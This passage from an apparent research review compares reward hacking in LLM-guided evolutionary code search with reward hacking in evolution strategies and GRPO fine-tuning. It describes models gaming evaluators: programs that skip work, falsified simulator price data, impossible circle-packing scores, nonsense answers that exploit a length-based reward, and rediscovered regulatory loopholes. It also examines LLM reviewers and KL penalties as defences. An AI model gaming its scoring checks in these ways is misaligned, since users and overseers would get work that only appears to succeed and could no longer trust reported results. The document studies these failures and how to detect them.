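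A better prompt might have made these violations less likely, but its benefit is limited by the number of candidates in a run, which was typically more than 5,000 in Bérczi's runs. Suppose 1 in 100 proposals contains a working exploit, and a good prompt cuts this to 1 in 1,000. A run of 5,000 would then contain about 5 exploits on average instead of 50, and the chance of at least one would still be over 99 percent. The prompt would have to cut the rate to about 1 in 7,200 to bring that chance below one half. A single exploit may be enough to spread if it scores higher than everything else, because selection then breeds from it.

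*ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes another system of this kind, treats evaluation and advice separately. It says users must design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand, and discusses advice in the prompt as something that affects final performance.

### Removing exploits during a run

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined the scoring code for five tasks and found that three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the work. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it earned. In three runs, the exploit filled the top of the archive, and the researchers had to exclude those runs from their results.

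Rerunning a suspicious program does not always expose an exploit. In one task, which was to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers, the simulator calculated the cost from price data that the program itself had submitted. A program could submit false prices and get a fraction of the true cost on every run. The researchers could catch this only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. One search method's best result on this task came from an exploit of this kind, and removing it lowered the reported figure from 1.08 to 1.05.

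Repeated independent sampling asks the language model for many new programs and keeps the highest-scoring one. For another task, the researchers note that without their checks, even this method would have delivered an exploit. So exploits can appear without many generations of selection, though selection makes them much more numerous.

When people repair the evaluator only between runs, an exploit can still spread during a run. Vesper, the system Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, is designed to prevent this. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second language model reads the code and judges whether it really solves the problem. Vesper bars candidates flagged as hacks from breeding, however high their scores.

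Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii. Each condition had only two runs. The table shows the average number of candidates, the average share flagged, and the best result of the two runs. It covers only the versions in which the model could not consult a database of past attempts.

| Model that writes the programs | Review of candidates | Candidates per run | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score |
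|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

When GPT-5.2-Codex could also consult the database, the reviewer flagged 16.6 percent of its candidates. Without a reviewer, the same model produced scores above ten billion. Such scores are impossible because the circles can't cover more than the area of the square, which keeps the sum of 26 radii below √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues could therefore discard every score above 3 from the unreviewed runs afterwards.

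After this clean-up, the unreviewed runs had the same best score as the reviewed ones. Ishibashi and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that review improved the stronger model's results. With the database, the reviewed runs did slightly worse than the unreviewed ones (2.63110 against 2.63599). The good programs may have appeared before the hacks, or survived in one of Vesper's five separate populations. Review also uses part of the budget, which probably explains why it lowered the weaker model's score, since that model had no hacks to remove.

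The review kept absurd scores out of Vesper's breeding population and final result, but it did not lead to better packings. Review would be more valuable on a task where nobody knows the highest possible score, because a simple cut-off like 3 would not be available, but it would also be harder to check. The percentages count only what the reviewer flagged, and the reviewer was GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the weaker of the two models. A subtle hack that scored 2.7 could have passed both the reviewer and the cut-off, although none of the best scores was high enough to suggest that this happened.

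The stronger model's higher rate of hacks suggests a risk in relying on human knowledge in the variation step. Both models learned from human writing and code, and the more capable one used that knowledge to cheat more often. The size of the difference is uncertain, with one task and two runs per condition, but the result is consistent with Dharna and colleagues' description of a NetHack agent that found a loophole less well-informed agents had missed.

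## A direct comparison of reward hacking in evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

The experiments with Vesper counted hacks in one kind of search. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model on the same hackable score by an evolutionary method and by reinforcement learning, and looked for hacks in both. They did not compare guided and unguided evolution, but they also varied a penalty that keeps the reinforcement learner close to its original behaviour, which is relevant to human guidance.

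### Thirty noisy copies

Most of the evolutionary searches described so far keep a population and breed from its better members. The evolution strategies that Qiu and colleagues used keep a single model. One step goes like this:

1. The program makes N copies of the model and adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Each copy answers the training questions and gets a score.
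3. The program rescales the N scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. It moves the original model's weights towards the noise of the copies that scored above average and away from the noise of the others, then discards the copies.

In symbols, the update is

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ,

where θ stands for the weights, εₙ for the noise in copy n, Zₙ for its rescaled score and α for the step size. The copy itself has the weights θ + σεₙ, so σ sets how strong the noise is. Suppose there are two copies, and one particular weight has noise of 0.8 in the better copy and −0.4 in the worse one. The rescaled scores are 1 and −1, so the weight changes by α · ½ · (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.6α.

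Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for models with billions of weights, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million. The number needed seems to depend on the score. Cho and Han report in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that training on right-or-wrong scores often takes about 30 copies, while a finer-grained score can work with one.

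The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of answers from one model, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and uses gradients to make the words of the better answers more likely. Evolution strategies instead try out different models.

### The conciseness test

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, to give shorter answers. Each question came with a short correct answer, and the reward was

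−|length of the model's answer − length of the correct answer|,

measured in characters. The correct answer to "3+5=" is "8". A model that replies "3 + 5 = 8" uses nine characters and gets −8, whereas one that replies "#" gets 0, the highest possible reward. Nonsense of the right length therefore scores as well as the correct answer.

Training used only two questions, the sum and whether penguins can fly. The test used eight others, such as the capital of France, with 20 sampled answers to each. Both methods generated 30 answers per training question at each step, and every run lasted 1,000 steps. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds.

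For GRPO, the researchers tried weights from 0 to 1 for a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. They used no such penalty for evolution strategies. The table gives averages and standard deviations for the settings with an average reward above 0.85. A reward of 1 means a perfect match in length, and 0 means a gap of 2,000 characters.

| Method | KL penalty weight | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
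|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

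With a penalty weight of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols. Larger penalties prevented this, but the useful range was narrow because at 0.1 and above, GRPO's rewards stayed close to the original model's. Evolution strategies produced no nonsense in any run and reached similar rewards while changing the model's answers less.

### What the averages leave out

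Qiu and colleagues excluded the hacked models from the averages and did not report how many there were, so the top two rows of the table describe only the GRPO runs that stayed clean. A standard deviation requires at least two runs, so presumably one or two of the four runs in each of these settings produced hacked models. All eight evolution strategies runs in the table stayed clean. This differs from the GRPO results, but a method that hacked in one run out of four on average would still produce eight clean runs 10 percent of the time.

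The exclusion probably also explains why the GRPO models trained without a KL penalty have the lowest divergence in the KL column, even though the penalty should reduce divergence. That row omits the hacked models, which had presumably moved furthest from the original. The table therefore can't be used to judge how much the penalty reduced divergence.

Another problem is that the two methods may have optimized the reward to different degrees. A reward of 0.919 means an average gap of about 160 characters, when the correct answers are at most a few characters long. A model that had fully exploited the reward would score 1. Qiu and colleagues point out that evolution strategies avoided hacking at rewards comparable to GRPO's, but those GRPO rewards come from runs that had not hacked either. If the hacked runs scored much higher, evolution strategies may not have optimized hard enough to reach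 the exploit.

A model could also hack the reward with fluent wrong answers, which are less obvious than nonsensical symbols. If it named Milan as the capital of France, it would get the full reward because "Milan" is as long as "Paris". Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as a stand-in for answer quality and don't report how many answers were correct, so they could have missed fluent wrong answers under either method.

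The result about consistency is firmer, though the headline figure overstates it. The paper reports that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs as those of evolution strategies. That figure compares the most variable GRPO setting with the less variable of the two evolution strategies settings, but even the smallest ratio in the table is nearly five.

### What the penalty says about human guidance

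The original Qwen model learned largely from human text and examples of good answers, so penalizing divergence from it is much like penalizing distance from human demonstrations. People rarely answer a sum with a meaningless symbol, so making such answers common greatly increases the KL divergence from the original model. The GRPO runs are indirect evidence that a constraint based on human examples can stop a hack that people would rarely commit.

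But this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies never hacked the reward and never had a penalty, so human guidance had no hacking to reduce. A test of guidance would need a task on which evolution strategies do hack. The evolutionary search also had human influence from the start, because it began with the same pretrained model. The test therefore shows that a search seeded this way needed no further guidance to avoid hacking for 1,000 steps on one task.

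Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found a KL penalty much less effective in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning in simulations of real regulations with later amendments removed, and counted how many of the original loopholes the models rediscovered. In three high-stakes simulations, models without any defence found 70 percent of these loopholes, and adding a KL penalty changed this only slightly. The most effective defence, which made the models' answers less varied, lowered it to 57 percent.

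The kind of exploit may explain the difference, since staying close to human behaviour does little to prevent exploits that people already use. One model proposed saving money on flights by booking a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. People have written a great deal about this trick, and a plan to use it reads like ordinary travel advice, whereas a string of symbols is easy to notice.

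### Broad regions and isolated exploits

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation for the clean runs is that evolution strategies optimize a whole neighbourhood of models. The quantity they maximize is the average score of noisy copies,

E[R(θ + σε)],

and not the score R(θ) of the model alone. A hacked solution, they argue, usually has no good solutions around it.

Suppose a hacked model scores 1, but noise breaks the hack in nine copies out of ten, and the broken copies score 0.5. The copies average 0.55, so evolution strategies favour an honest model that scores 0.9 and whose copies average 0.88. But if the hack survives in nine copies out of ten, the average rises to 0.95 and evolution strategies favour the hacked model, so the explanation works only for fragile hacks.

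It is unclear whether nonsense answers are fragile. They may not be, because every string of the right length gets full marks, so noise that only swaps one symbol for another does not lower the reward. Adding the same noise to the hacked GRPO models and checking whether their rewards collapse would be an easy, direct test. Qiu and colleagues do not report doing this, and they acknowledge that their explanation of why the two methods behave so differently still needs direct evidence.

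They also argue that GRPO is more likely to find a hack by chance, because it makes a random choice at every word and a single nonsensical symbol can be enough. The update rule in evolution strategies suggests a related reason. Suppose one noisy copy out of 30 finds an exploit with an enormous score. Rescaling caps its Z at √29, or about 5.4, however large the score. The step size α is half of σ in these experiments, so that copy can move the model at most 9 percent of the way towards itself. Unless the weights in between score well too, the next 30 copies will probably not repeat the exploit. GRPO also rescales scores within each group, but it raises the probability of the symbols that earned the reward.

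Later work gives the explanation some indirect support. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model with both methods on four tasks, including arithmetic and chemistry. They then moved the original model's weights in a straight line towards each trained model and beyond. Accuracy rose within a very short distance in GRPO's direction and fell quickly past the trained model. It rose gradually over a much longer distance in the direction of evolution strategies, as one would expect of a broader region. However, none of these solutions was a hack. Hoy and colleagues also found a smooth path between the two trained models with no drop in accuracy, so at least those GRPO solutions that are not hacks are not isolated.

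*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares training runs that hacked their reward with clean runs. The main directions in which training changed the weights shifted much more in the runs that hacked. Restricting updates to directions taken from a clean reference delayed the hacking. This suggests that hacking and learning the intended task can change the weights in different directions, but it doesn't show that hacked solutions are fragile.

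If averaging over noise protects evolution strategies from reward hacking, hacks should become more common as the noise gets weaker. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that with too little noise, the search may overfit the rewards it observes and get stuck near a local optimum, but they did not count hacks.

Even if the explanation is correct, it would not extend to evolutionary search in general. Liu, Mou and colleagues also ran a search that evolved prompts, left the model's weights alone, and scored each strategy separately instead of averaging over noisy copies of a model. With the same number of attempts, it found 53 percent of the historical loopholes, against 61 percent for reinforcement learning. On invented regulations with planted loopholes, each method found about 52 percent. When the researchers moved those regulations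 to fictional worlds, evolution found 59 percent and reinforcement learning 52 percent, though many of the evolved strategies were less feasible.

### Drift in what the score ignores

With only 30 copies, noise in weights that don't affect the score never cancels completely, and the remainder builds up from step to step as a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive its expected size. After T steps in a model with d weights, the squared distance from the starting point is about

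α²Td/N.

For their first task, with α = 0.00075, 100 steps, four billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 87. They measured 87.3, against 1.0 for GRPO, so nearly all of the movement was random. A solution that keeps its score through it must tolerate noise well, which fits the idea of broad regions. But random movement can still change behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

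Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that training with evolution strategies can weaken a model's other abilities. They reran Qiu and colleagues' code on smaller models, using an arithmetic puzzle and three sets of maths problems. The reinforcement learning method GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, although Qiu and colleagues had reported that evolution strategies clearly did better on the puzzle. They also tested whether models trained on the puzzle could still choose sensible endings for everyday descriptions. Accuracy on this task stayed stable with GRPO, but with evolution strategies it fell by about 10 percent from its best level and kept falling after the puzzle score had levelled off.

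In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, including Qiu, describe the losses as drift that often reverses later in training. They also found that GRPO can cause forgetting. In their tests on the puzzle, average accuracy on six other tasks fell by 5.2 points with 30 copies and 0.6 with 128, and rose by 0.3 with 256. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values after every step cut the drop in accuracy with 30 copies to about 1 point, but reduced the 45-point gain on the puzzle by 1 to 1.5 points.

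Ba and colleagues found that other skills generally survived, despite large changes in the weights. They think Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted a small training set of 200 examples. The conciseness test had two examples.

The drift also limits what the low KL values in the conciseness test show, because Qiu and colleagues measured them on short questions much like the training ones. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on maths, evolution strategies shifted its chemistry answers by 0.62 nats and GRPO shifted them by 0.01. They conclude that the KL advantage of evolution strategies "is not universal".

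So a constraint based on human behaviour might be useful for evolution strategies even on tasks where they don't lead to reward hacking, because it could preserve what the score doesn't measure. Schweighofer and colleagues' pull towards the starting weights is a crude version of this, because it acts on the weights, which are a poor guide to behaviour. Even with the pull, the model trained with evolution strategies ended up more than ten times as far from its starting weights as the model trained with GRPO, but the two models' answers on other tasks had changed by similar amounts. Schweighofer and colleagues did not test whether the pull affects reward hacking.

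Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. The conciseness test did not measure guardrails, and Schweighofer and colleagues leave the effect on safety to future work.
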